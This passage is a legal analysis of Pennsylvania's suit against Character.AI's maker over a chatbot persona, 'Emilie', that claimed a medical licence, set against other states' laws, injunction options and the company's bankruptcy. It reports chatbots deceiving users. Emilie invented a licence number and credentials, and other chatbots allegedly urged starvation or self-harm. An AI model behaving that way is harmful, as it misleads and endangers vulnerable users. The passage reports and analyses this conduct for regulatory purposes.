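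The objection is much weaker for false licences. McDermott points out that virtually every state has a ban similar to Pennsylvania's, so a company could comply almost everywhere with one version of its product by training its model never to claim a licence. State medical boards can also coordinate. In May 2026 the Federation of State Medical Boards set up a group to draft model guidelines on AI tools in medicine, according to Cooley. The single product rule doesn't exist yet and might not cover an entertainment site if adopted, while the licensing laws already apply to anyone who claims to be a doctor.

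A national rule against false licence claims could also come from Congress. One bill, H.R. 7985, would forbid companies in fields such as health care, finance and law to let a chatbot imply that it holds a professional licence. It would address Emilie's licence number without anyone having to decide whether she is a medical device. But the Congressional Research Service describes the bill as covering companies "operating in certain sectors", and Character Technologies could argue that its sector is entertainment.

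## Other states' laws and lawsuits on chatbots and licensed professions

Pennsylvania sued under a 1985 statute, while several other states have passed laws aimed at chatbots like Emilie. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) bars AI from implying that it holds a health care licence. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also bar AI from providing therapy. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill whose Senate version is S7263A, would make operators liable even if they tell users that they are talking to a machine.

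| Measure | What it forbids | Date | Penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Terms in an AI's advertising or functionality that falsely imply a health care licence | Signed October 11, 2025 | Injunction, plus the penalties in existing licensing laws; each term is a separate violation | The licensing board for the profession |
| Illinois HB 1806 | Offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Signed August 1, 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
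| Nevada AB 406 | Claiming that an AI is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor; offering AI specifically programmed for mental health care | In force since July 1, 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
| New York S7263A (not law) | Knowingly permitting a chatbot to impersonate a licensed professional | Amended May 26, 2026 | Up to $15,000 per day | Attorney general |

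### Forbidding AI to claim a licence

California already made it a crime for unlicensed people to use words or letters that imply a licence to practise a health profession. AB 489 lets the state enforce those bans against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such terms in its "advertising or functionality".

This wording would spare the Board two of its hardest arguments. "Functionality" seems to cover what a chatbot writes in a conversation as well as what its maker advertises. Because the law names developers and deployers, a regulator wouldn't have to show that a company "held itself out" through a character. Another clause bars AI from implying that a licensed human is providing the care, as Emilie did by claiming a degree from Imperial College and seven years of practice.

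AB 489 doesn't mention fiction or disclaimers, so Character Technologies could still argue in California that a role-playing character's claims imply nothing about the real world. Section 230 and the First Amendment would also apply there, since state law can't override either.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) says the bill "clarifies" that the existing bans apply to AI companies. The Board could cite this as a sign that ordinary licensing laws already covered AI companies. The company could reply that if they did, California would not have needed a new law. Neither argument helps much in a Pennsylvania court, which has to interpret a different statute.

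The Medical Board of California can ask a court for an injunction, so it could bring nearly the same case as Pennsylvania's under a clearer statute. The board's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists only two plans for the law, a newsletter item and, if needed, work on a code for tracking enforcement.

Delaware's new law instead forbids a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", according to Cooley. It also bars these entities from practising medicine or getting a licence. This makes clear that the ban covers software, but a chatbot can't pay a fine, so a regulator would still have to find a company to hold responsible.

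Bans on false licence claims are becoming common in laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists misrepresentations about licensed services among the themes the twelve laws share, along with disclosure, protection of minors and crisis procedures. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect in September, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

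### Keeping AI out of therapy

The Illinois law defines therapy as services "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. Only a licensed professional may provide it, and that professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own. Emilie's offer to assess the investigator for depression might violate this law even if the chatbot had disclosed that it was unlicensed software, so its false licence number would hardly matter.

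That is the weakest part of Pennsylvania's case, because the petition contains so little evidence of actual practice. The Illinois department can also impose a fine after its own hearing, without first going to court. The Illinois law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. It has no exemption for fiction, so a company would have to argue that a role-played session isn't a therapy service.

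Nevada's 2025 law closely fits Emilie's case, since it covers claims that any "avatar or embodiment" of an AI system is a psychiatrist or a doctor. But when the system itself makes the claim, the provider is liable only if it "knowingly" caused or programmed the system to do so. The law's separate ban on AI care covers only systems "specifically programmed" to provide it. Character Technologies could argue that it programmed one model to play any role and didn't know about Emilie. Pennsylvania's 1985 Act is stricter on this point because it doesn't mention knowledge.

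As of November 10, seven states banned AI therapy chatbots, according to Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*. Five joined Illinois and Nevada this year, with dates from Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026):

- **Tennessee** (enacted April 1, effective July 1) forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI that represents itself as a qualified mental health professional.
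- **Maine** (April 13, effective July 29) treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice.
- **Colorado** (June 3, effective August 12) prohibits therapy chatbots and limits how psychotherapists may use AI. Sullivan (2026), in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*, gives June 3 as the effective date.
- **Vermont** (June 17, effective the same day) bars AI from delivering mental health services independently. DHInsights (2026) notes an exception for approved research studies.
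- **Rhode Island** (June 22, effective January 1, 2027) reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may not let AI make treatment decisions.

Tennessee seems out of place on this list. As described, its law, like California's, bans a claim about qualifications, so an AI that offered therapy while denying that it was a professional might comply.

These laws may also be narrower than the word "ban" suggests. Newsday reported that many of them don't cover general chatbots that companies don't explicitly market for therapy. It's therefore unclear whether they would apply to a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist on an entertainment site, and the FDA might struggle to regulate one for much the same reason. Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans, while others have changed nothing and are waiting for clearer rules.

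California may combine both approaches. In September, *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) described a bill by state senator Steve Padilla that would let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. California is not on the November list, which suggests the bill had not become law by then.

### New York's bill on disclaimers

S7263A would forbid an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate "an actual or fictitious practitioner" if a human doing the same would commit the crime of unlicensed practice or unlicensed use of a professional title. The bill also covers impersonating lawyers. An operator could not escape liability by telling users that they are talking to a non-human system.

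Dechert sets this bill beside Pennsylvania's suit because it deals directly with the company's main public defence. The bill may do so less completely than it seems to, because its ban on disclaimers mentions only notices that the character is an AI, and Character.AI's general notice also says that everything the character says is fiction. The bill's term "fictitious practitioner" helps the state because it covers invented doctors as well as stolen identities, but the impersonation must still be something that would be a crime if a person did it. An actor who plays a doctor commits no crime, so the company could also argue under this bill that its characters are fiction.

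The word "knowingly" creates a further difficulty. Under the bill, operators are deemed to know that a chatbot can't lawfully practise a profession, so they can't plead ignorance of the law, but they aren't deemed to know what each chatbot is claiming. With millions of characters on its site, Character Technologies could say that it didn't know about Emilie until the state complained. That excuse would be weaker after a complaint, or if the company itself had labelled the character as medical.

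Impersonation is also exempt when it results from users intentionally circumventing the operator's terms or safeguards. This seems fair when somebody works hard to trick a chatbot into claiming a licence, but it would be less fair if a company could ban fake doctors in its terms, leave its model unchanged and then blame the user who wrote the character.

An earlier version of the New York bill went much further, barring "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it and letting people sue (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). Bloomberg Government's commentary *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that a chatbot with an invented bar number is a real problem, but objected that the bill reached "far beyond impersonation" and left courts to guess where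 information ends and practice begins. The amended version fixes much of this by dropping the language on substantive advice, and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

The bill is not law. Dechert reported in June that the Senate had passed it on May 26, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows only that senators amended it that day. They sent it back to the Rules Committee on June 5, as the legislature was finishing its work for the year, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) page still lists it there. The Assembly's version reached its third reading, the last stage before a vote, on June 1. Both versions will lapse at the end of the year unless legislators return to pass them.

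New York did enact a different chatbot law in October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, effective January 1, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. S7263A would also have covered adults who asked a chatbot about its licence.

### What Pennsylvania's own bills would add

Pennsylvania's legislators have also worked mostly on protecting children. The four reforms Shapiro proposed in his budget address, including age checks and reminders that a chatbot isn't human, had much the same aim.

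House Bill 2006, by Representative Melissa Shusterman, would restrict chatbots' interactions with minors and penalise platforms that encourage self-harm or violence, according to MyChesCo's *Pennsylvania House Panel Advances AI Chatbot Safety Bill*. The House passed it 133 to 70 on September 28. The attorney general would enforce it, with fines of up to $100,000 per day for each violation. According to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026), Jason Ortitay, the leading Republican on the committee that handled the bill, objected that companies would have to collect more information on everyone, including which users are children. The Senate had passed its own bill on children and chatbots by May, as Downard noted. Neither bill appears to have become law before the two-year session ended on November 30, when pending bills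 lapse.

Shapiro signed House Bill 2474 in late October. It strengthens the requirements for reporting AI-generated child sexual abuse material and adds provisions on hazing, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pennsylvania law expands protections against AI abuse, hazing* (2026). Shapiro had also asked legislators to bar chatbots from producing sexual content featuring children, which a reporting requirement does not do.

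Other bills come closer to Emilie:

- **House Bill 1993**, also by Shusterman, deals with the use of AI in mental health therapy. It went to a House committee in October 2025, and LegiList's *HB 1993* (2025) shows no later action.
- **House Bill 2100**, the Protecting Patients Act, would regulate mental health chatbots and bar their suppliers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information, by BillTrack50's summary. It would give duties to the state's licensing bureau. It has been in committee since December 2025, according to LegiList's *HB 2100* (2025).
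- **House Bill 1925** would make health care providers and insurers disclose their use of AI and leave substantive decisions to humans. A House committee approved it by 19 votes to 7 on May 5, the day Shapiro announced the suit, although hospitals and insurers opposed it, Downard reported.

House Bill 1993 could add the most to the Medical Practice Act. If it banned AI therapy as the Illinois law does, the state would not have to prove a false claim to act against a chatbot that offers therapy. Such a ban could also cover "Therapist", the far more popular character whose counselling licence falls outside the Board's statute. House Bill 2100 would protect what patients tell a chatbot, since the Act has no such protection for software. House Bill 1925 would not apply to Character.AI, because the company is neither a provider nor an insurer.

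For the suit over Emilie, though, a short amendment like California's would be more useful than any of these. It could state that the ban on holding oneself out as licensed covers companies whose AI claims a licence, and that a court may order them to stop. Without it, the Board has to persuade judges of both points.

### Utah's exception for AI

A licensing law bans an activity except by people the state has approved, and legislators can write an exception for software too. Utah has gone furthest, letting an AI prescribe within a supervised pilot. Pennsylvania would call this unlicensed practice, but it is lawful in Utah under the state's conditions.

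Utah has a separate law for mental health chatbots, HB 452, signed in March 2025. It requires a chatbot to identify itself as AI before the user starts, again after a week's absence, and whenever the user asks (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map*). The chatbot's supplier may not sell users' health details. A supplier that writes a thorough safety policy and files it with the state's consumer protection division is protected from claims that it practised therapy without a licence. According to Cooley, Utah also has an agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health app, that gives the company regulatory flexibility if it operates on agreed terms.

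Utah's approach lets the state learn from a product in use while keeping a way to stop it. A ban doesn't show whether an AI could safely treat a person who would otherwise wait months for an appointment. The weakness of Utah's approach is that a supplier gets its protection by filing a policy, which proves little about the quality of care, whereas a doctor has to pass exams.

Utah's exceptions would offer little legal protection for the Emilie chatbot even if Pennsylvania copied them. They cover companies that tell the state what their product does and accept supervision, whereas Character Technologies says it offers no medical service. Permission to give therapy also wouldn't allow a chatbot to invent a licence number, just as a psychiatrist may not use a colleague's. Delaware, by contrast, bars non-human entities from getting a licence.

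### Suits and investigations in other states

Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI. Its attorney general, Russell Coleman, filed the case under consumer protection law in Franklin Circuit Court on January 8, 2026, alleging that the company had preyed on children and led them into self-harm. Much of the detail in the complaint was redacted until Coleman's office released an unredacted version in October.

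The newly visible passages describe chats from 2025. One chatbot allegedly insulted a user who was worried about their weight and told them to starve themselves for a week or two. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that another allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The complaint says some of the users were children but doesn't give the ages of those in the examples. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October and couldn't, possibly because the company has since added safety measures.

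Kentucky alleges that chatbots gave dangerous advice, which doesn't depend on their claiming to be licensed. Pennsylvania's case involves a chatbot that clearly claimed a licence, but no dangerous advice. A licensing board would struggle to act against the chatbot that recommended starvation if it never posed as a professional. Kentucky, however, has to prove more than the Board does about what the company did to consumers.

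Texas acted earlier, in August 2025, when Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio over claims that they market themselves as mental health tools, and demanded internal records, Lopopolo reports. The investigation grew out of an inquiry into how Character.AI collects data from minors. The investigation of mental health claims does not appear to have led to a suit against Character.AI.

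In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws, according to Levy. As one part of a much broader case, the states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and that OpenAI had presented it as safe when it wasn't, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". These suits may be a better guide than Pennsylvania's to the future of medical chatbots, because they concern a general assistant that people consult about their health without any role-play. But the states' claims are about whether a company misled the public about safety, so even a complete victory would not decide whether ChatGPT practises medicine.

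### Has another licensing board copied Pennsylvania?

No other state licensing board appears to have sued a chatbot company for unlicensed practice. Boards can send private warnings, so some may have acted without the public knowing. Lopopolo thinks nearly every other state could use the "same playbook". Cooley calls Pennsylvania's case a roadmap for licensing boards but says it is too early to tell if many will follow.

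Some delay is to be expected, because a board that waits can see how judges treat the fiction defence and Section 230 before it spends money on its own suit. The attorneys general who have acted also have good reason to prefer consumer protection law, which lets them pursue harm to children and deceptive marketing in one case. Still, although Pennsylvania filed quickly, seven months without a similar suit from another state is mild evidence against Lopopolo's view that existing laws are the fastest way to hold these companies to account.

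### Could the federal government override these laws?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order does not itself override state law, as Cooley explains. It provides for the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to review "onerous" ones, and the White House to recommend legislation that would displace conflicting state laws. Trump has also warned states not to regulate AI, according to Levy, but New York and California still passed new laws this autumn.

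A president can't cancel a state statute by executive order. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Only Congress could override a whole class of state AI laws, and it has not done so.

The executive order would be hard to use against the Medical Practice Act, because the Act isn't an AI law and doesn't mention models or chatbots. The Board is asking the court to treat Character Technologies like anyone else who falsely claims to hold a licence. The order would be much easier to use against the Illinois and Nevada laws, which mention AI explicitly.

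A federal statute could reach further, depending on its wording. If it displaced only state laws that single out AI, the Board's case would survive. If it barred states from enforcing any law against a developer over what its model writes, the Act's age would not protect the case. Congress displaced state laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes and services, for example, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Supreme Court held that this blocked states from using even their general consumer protection laws against fare advertisements.

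Congress could also legislate on credentials without displacing the states. Downard described a bipartisan bill in May that would ban AI companions for minors and make chatbots regularly tell all users that they are not human and lack professional credentials. A company could obey both that rule and Pennsylvania's Act, so the two would not normally conflict unless Congress made its rule the only one. An order against false licence claims would therefore be fairly safe. The Justice Department could more easily portray an order limiting what chatbots may say about depression as state regulation of AI through an older law.

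## What the court can order and where the case stands

If the Board proves that Character Technologies practised medicine unlawfully, the Medical Practice Act requires the Commonwealth Court to issue an injunction ordering it to stop. Neither the Act nor the petition specifies what the company would have to change. The court does not appear to have made any rulings in the case as of December 6, 2026, seven months after the Board filed it.

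### An order the court must issue

Under section 422.38 of the Act, courts "may" enjoin unlawful practice when the Board asks them to. But once a court determines that somebody has engaged in it, the court "shall enjoin him from so practicing". Judges can normally refuse an injunction even after finding a breach, for example because the defendant has stopped and seems unlikely to start again. The word "shall" appears to remove most of that choice. The Board also doesn't have to show that anyone "is individually injured", which helps the state because the only user in the petition is its own investigator.

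Because the section's test is whether the defendant "has engaged" in unlawful practice, one proven instance might be enough, and the company probably couldn't end the case by deleting Emilie. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors' chats "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A voluntary promise to stop false licence claims could be reversed in the same way.

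The word "so" in "so practicing" helps the company because it limits the order to the conduct the court has found. If the judges found only that a character had falsely claimed a licence, an order against discussing depression would go beyond what the Board had proved.

Under the Act, the procedure is otherwise the same as in any other injunction suit, so a judge would decide the facts without a jury. In *Buffalo Township v. Jones* (2002), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a party seeking a final injunction must show a clear right to it but doesn't have to show immediate or irreparable harm. A final injunction would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the company broke the Act.

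The petition seeks no money, although the standard notice at the front warns the company that it "may lose money or property". The company would face a financial penalty in this case only if it disobeyed a court order and was held in contempt. Section 422.38 leaves the Board free to pursue other civil penalties, though probably not for the licence claim alone.

### Did the state ask for a preliminary injunction?

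In its petition, Pennsylvania asks only for a final order and gives no reason why the court should act sooner. But the Shapiro Administration announced on May 5 that the state was seeking a preliminary injunction, which would apply during the case, and repeated this the next day. Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI developer, alleging chatbots claimed to be medical professionals* (2026) reported that the state requested one in the suit itself, and in June Dechert still described the state as seeking one.

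In the Commonwealth Court, a party can ask for a preliminary injunction in a separate document called an application for special relief. The Board may have filed one, but no application appears to be public, and no hearing on one has been reported. Alternatively, the governor's office may have used "preliminary injunction" loosely to mean the final order the petition requests, and journalists and lawyers may have repeated the term. That seems quite plausible because the announcement was written for the public, but only the court's docket could confirm which explanation is correct.

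### The test for a preliminary injunction

In *Summit Towne Centre v. Shoe Show of Rocky Mount* (2003), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court listed six things an applicant has to show:

1. The injunction is necessary to prevent immediate and irreparable harm that money couldn't make good.
2. Refusing it would do more harm than granting it.
3. It would restore the situation that existed just before the alleged wrong.
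4. The applicant has a clear right to relief and is likely to win.
5. The order is reasonably suited to stopping the conduct.
6. It would not harm the public interest.

Irreparable harm, the first requirement, is often hard for private parties to prove, but Pennsylvania law makes it easier for the state. In *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission v. Israel* (1947), a case about taxis operating without a required certificate, the state Supreme Court reasoned that when legislators make conduct unlawful, they in effect declare it harmful to the public, so continuing it causes irreparable harm. Under this rule, the Board wouldn't need to find a patient whom Emilie had hurt.

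The rule assumes that the conduct is unlawful, though, which the company disputes. The Board would have to show a clear right to relief (the fourth requirement) under a statute that no court seems to have applied to a chatbot. But in *SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania v. Commonwealth* (2014), a dispute over the closure of state health centres, the Supreme Court said that an applicant need not prove its case at this stage. It only has to show that there are substantial legal questions to resolve, and the suit over Emilie raises many.

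Delay could hurt the Board more. If it has not applied for a preliminary injunction in seven months, the company can fairly question any later claim that the harm is immediate.

The company could also argue that a preliminary order would silence speech before a court had decided whether the speech was lawful. Pennsylvania's constitution strictly limits such orders. In *Willing v. Mazzocone* (1978), the state Supreme Court threw out an injunction against a woman who had walked near Philadelphia's courts wearing a sign that accused her former lawyers of stealing from her. A judge could fairly easily distinguish that case if the order covered only false licence claims, because the woman was airing a grievance about her lawyers, while Emilie was answering a question about its own qualifications.

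Private applicants usually have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves to be a mistake. State agencies are exempt, so the company would have no bond to draw on if it redesigned its product and then won. That is another reason for a judge to keep a preliminary order narrow. An order barring chatbots from claiming invented licences would cost the company little and probably has a reasonable chance of being granted. The case for an early order against all medical conversation looks weak.

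### What would the company have to change?

The petition's request mostly repeats the words of the Act. If the court ordered the company not to practise medicine unlawfully, the parties would still disagree about what that meant, and the Board would have trouble enforcing the order. Pennsylvania courts generally hold someone in contempt only if the order was clear and specific and the person deliberately violated it with wrongful intent. The Board therefore needs to propose a more specific order.

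The court could order Character.AI to remove characters with medical titles. Bot Mutiny reports on a notice in which attorneys general say they want any buyer of the platform to remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys. Pennsylvania's attorney general signed the notice, so part of the state's government has already described what it would accept. However, the Medical Practice Act's ban on posing as a doctor doesn't cover therapists or attorneys.

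Removal would be easy to check but would miss many cases. A filter that looked only at names would not have caught Emilie, whose title was in the description, or a character that becomes a doctor during the chat, as the Replika character in White's test did. A broader filter would remove Doctor Strange, historians with doctorates and every surgeon in a hospital drama, few of whom would mislead a patient, and it would still leave the most harmful claim possible.

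Blocking licence claims in the model's replies would be more precise. Character.AI could train its model to step out of character when someone asks about a licence, or have a second program check each reply before the user sees it. This seems feasible, since replies from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini contained no licence claims in White's test.

The check would have to be based on meaning, because false licence numbers don't share a format. Emilie's began with letters, while Dr. Jenna's on Talkie was 12345. A character can also claim to be "fully registered" without giving a number, or make the claim in Spanish or during an audio call. An overly sensitive check might interrupt a story about a pilot's licence, but that would be a much smaller loss than deleting the character.

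Even a good filter would let some false claims through. Pennsylvania has about 4% of the country's population, so perhaps 800,000 of the platform's 21 million American accounts are in the state. If one user in a hundred asked a medical character about its licence in a year, and the filter caught 99% of the false answers, about 80 would still get through. Both percentages are invented, and many of the accounts are probably inactive. An order that treated every false claim as a violation would be nearly impossible to obey. The wrongful-intent requirement gives the company some protection, but an order requiring specific safeguards and regular testing would be better. The Board could check the results with a free account, as its investigator did.

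The third option is to screen users by location, since the Board's authority covers practice in Pennsylvania. The company could hide medical characters from users in the state or block those users entirely. Websites usually estimate location from a user's internet address, which a virtual private network can disguise. If the company only hid the medical characters, a Philadelphia resident who works in New Jersey would see different characters at work and at home. Blocking the whole state would also deprive people of harmless fiction because of a few false claims.

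Blocking only the words "licensed in Pennsylvania" would be even worse. A patient in Scranton may be just as reassured by a bot that claims to be a medical professional from New York, as WNEP's bot reportedly did, and the Act bans holding oneself out as authorised to practise, whether or not one names the state.

The best order would probably bar characters from telling users in Pennsylvania that they hold a real medical licence, and require them to answer honestly when asked. They could keep titles such as "Doctor", at least where the context makes it clear that they are fictional.

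An agreement could have the same effect without a ruling. Bot Mutiny reports that several states investigated the company, including over chatbots posing as licensed professionals, and tried to negotiate terms but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy. It is unclear whether the Board took part in those talks.

### The court and its power over the company

The Pennsylvania Department of State bases the Commonwealth Court's jurisdiction on 42 Pa.C.S. § 761(a)(2), which covers civil suits by the state government. The Board could also have sued in a county court, which shares jurisdiction over such suits. One advantage of the Commonwealth Court is that the losing side can appeal directly to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, which could settle the question statewide.

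The Department of State's agencies have sought an injunction before, in a case described by the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2017). The state's athletic commission wanted to stop professional wrestling at a venue called the Sanctuary until the organiser, Trosky, got a promoter's licence. Two of the department's investigators had gone to a free show and taken photographs. In the suit over Emilie, the state also sent investigators to see what the public would see before it asked for an injunction. Unlike the wrestling case, that suit raises the question of who or what counts as a person.

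The court also needs power over the company, which is based in California and incorporated in Delaware. The petition says only that the company markets its service nationwide and that people in Pennsylvania can use it. The company could object that one free account in Harrisburg is too weak a connection to the state, especially since the state's own investigator opened it. That objection would probably fail if the Board showed that many Pennsylvanians use or pay for the service. The company would also lose the right to object if it didn't do so early in the case.

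Character.AI would have difficulty moving the case to federal court. Federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states, but a state doesn't count as a citizen for this purpose. Section 230 and the First Amendment are federal defences, which don't normally turn a state-law claim into a federal case. The law on moving lawsuits because of a bankruptcy also excludes suits that a government brings to enforce its regulatory powers.

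### What the public record shows

| Step | Position as of December 6, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Service | The department's chief counsel certified on May 1 that she was serving the company by certified mail, and its registered agent in Delaware by mail and in person |
| Company's response | Due 30 days after service, so June 1 at the earliest; no report of an appearance, answer or objections |
| Preliminary injunction | Announced on May 5; no report of an application or hearing |
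| Move to federal court | No report of one |
| Ruling | No report of one |

Later accounts also treat the case as undecided. In May, Duane Morris noted that the court had not found the company liable. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the attorneys general's October 14 notice cites the Board's allegations and mentions no decision.

The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania's *Court Opinions and Postings* listed no opinion in the case among its newest entries on December 4. This is weak evidence that the court has not acted, because judges can grant extensions, schedule hearings or even issue a preliminary injunction in a short order without an opinion.

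The lack of a reported response doesn't mean the company has defaulted. Lawyers often agree to extend the 30 days, and newspapers rarely cover routine filings. If the company did miss its deadline, the Board would normally have to give it ten days' written notice before seeking a default judgment. The company would most likely have started with preliminary objections, which in Pennsylvania let a defendant argue that a case should fail even if the alleged facts are true. The wrestling promoter filed such objections after the commission sued him in July 2016, and the court issued its opinion the following year, so seven months without a known ruling is not unusual.

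The court's next argument session is in Harrisburg from December 14 to 18, according to its calendar for the year (Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania, *In re*, 2025). It is unclear whether the judges will hear this case then. A single judge can also hear an application for a preliminary injunction outside those sessions. The company's bankruptcy filing on October 12 triggered the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against a bankrupt company and may have delayed the case further.

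## The company's bankruptcy and the sale of the platform

The bankruptcy probably does not stop the Board's suit, because federal law lets governments continue cases like this one. The sale of the platform is a bigger problem for the Board. If the sale closes around December 31 as planned, the Board will be suing a company that no longer runs any chatbots, and the new owner will probably argue that it isn't responsible for anything Emilie wrote. The Board could sue the new owner if characters keep claiming to be licensed, but it would need new evidence.

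### Why the company filed

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware on October 12, 2026 (No. 26-11603). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or, as here, looks for buyers. The company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists the company's high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement".

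Neither statement includes a figure for how much lawsuits and regulators contributed, but the company's finances suggest that they were not the main cause. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to Adams's court declaration, as reported in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). That is about $7 million a month, while revenue from all sources had peaked at $5.3 million a month, so the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued it.

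Legal trouble could still have contributed to the bankruptcy by putting off investors. Koebler points out that OpenAI and Anthropic also have enormous costs but have repeatedly raised new money. A company facing lawsuits over the deaths of children would presumably find that harder. Pennsylvania's suit can't have made it much harder, since the Board filed it only five months before the bankruptcy and asks for no money.

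### The automatic stay and its exception

The automatic stay on lawsuits begins without a judge's order and keeps creditors from racing each other to collect what is left. Someone suing for damages normally has to wait and file a claim in the bankruptcy case.

The police-power exception lets a government agency start or continue a case to enforce its "police and regulatory power", which includes protecting public health and safety. The agency can also enforce any judgment it wins, except one for money. A state can therefore ask a court to set a fine despite the stay, but it has to seek payment through the bankruptcy case, like other creditors.

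Courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware and Pennsylvania, usually ask two questions to decide whether the exception applies. The first is whether the government is protecting the public or its own financial interest in the company's property. The second is whether it is carrying out public policy or settling a dispute over private rights. Both answers should favor the Board, because it wants an order that protects patients in general and names no injured person who would benefit.

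*Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources*, a 1984 Pennsylvania case, is a close precedent. The state's environmental agency had asked the Commonwealth Court to order a bankrupt coal company to repair the land it had mined. The bankruptcy court decided that this violated the stay because the repairs would use money that could go to creditors. The Third Circuit disagreed, reasoning that obeying almost any order costs money and that this doesn't make the order a money judgment. Stopping characters from inventing licence numbers would also cost money, but probably far less than restoring a mine.

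The company might reply that the Medical Practice Act doesn't cover chatbots, so the Board has no regulatory power to enforce. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Board of Governors v. MCorp Financial* (1991), holding that a bankruptcy court doesn't have to decide whether an agency is using its power legitimately before the exception can apply. The Commonwealth Court would decide what the Act means, as it would have without the bankruptcy.

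The exception lifts only the automatic halt, so Character Technologies could still ask the bankruptcy judge for a separate order pausing Pennsylvania's suit, for example because defending it would disrupt the sale. There is no report that it has done so. If the case has not moved forward since October, the most likely reason is that the parties or the court chose to wait for the sale. Federal law still requires the company to obey state law while it operates in bankruptcy.

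### Nine conditions for a buyer

On October 14, two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's Dave Sunday, submitted a notice of interest to the bankruptcy court. A party files such a notice to declare its stake in the case and reserve its rights, without objecting to anything (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining notice of interest*).

The notice mentions the Board's suit and the failed talks between several states and the company. The attorneys general were now, in effect, asking whoever bought the business for similar terms.

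Bot Mutiny lists what they wanted a buyer to do:

- remove characters that hold themselves out as therapists, doctors or attorneys
- check users' ages without relying only on the birthdates they enter
- restrict minors' open-ended chats
- have safeguards for users in crisis
- run a privacy programme
- let users opt out of advertising on all their devices at once
- train models on chats only as far as users and parents had validly consented
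- give all users a chance to delete their data before the sale
- stop misleading people about safety and about whether characters are human

Only the first would deal directly with Emilie. Most of the others concern children or personal data, as did the publicity. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that could present themselves as doctors, but mainly to explain how the company came to hold private conversations about users' mental health. The Illinois Attorney General used nearly the same wording.

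### What happened to the condition about doctors

The states' first dispute was over the bidding rules. Disney had offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology, and the company made Disney the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer sets the starting point for an auction. By October 28, 39 states and the District of Columbia had backed an objection to the rules. They complained that Disney would get the company's staff and a $700,000 fee even if it was outbid, according to *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (Rijo, 2026).

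At a hearing on October 30, the judge indicated that these objections would fail, and the order approving the rules followed on November 4. The states still gained something, because the final rules no longer treated silence as consent, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*. The order set out how bidders would compete but left open what a buyer would have to do about characters posing as doctors.

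A day later, the company filed a standard contract for prospective buyers of the assets outside Disney's licence, including the app. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that it contained none of the nine conditions. Under the contract, an attorney general's investigation or objection didn't count as a "material adverse effect", the contract's test for serious problems with the business. A buyer would therefore have difficulty using the states' complaints to back out.

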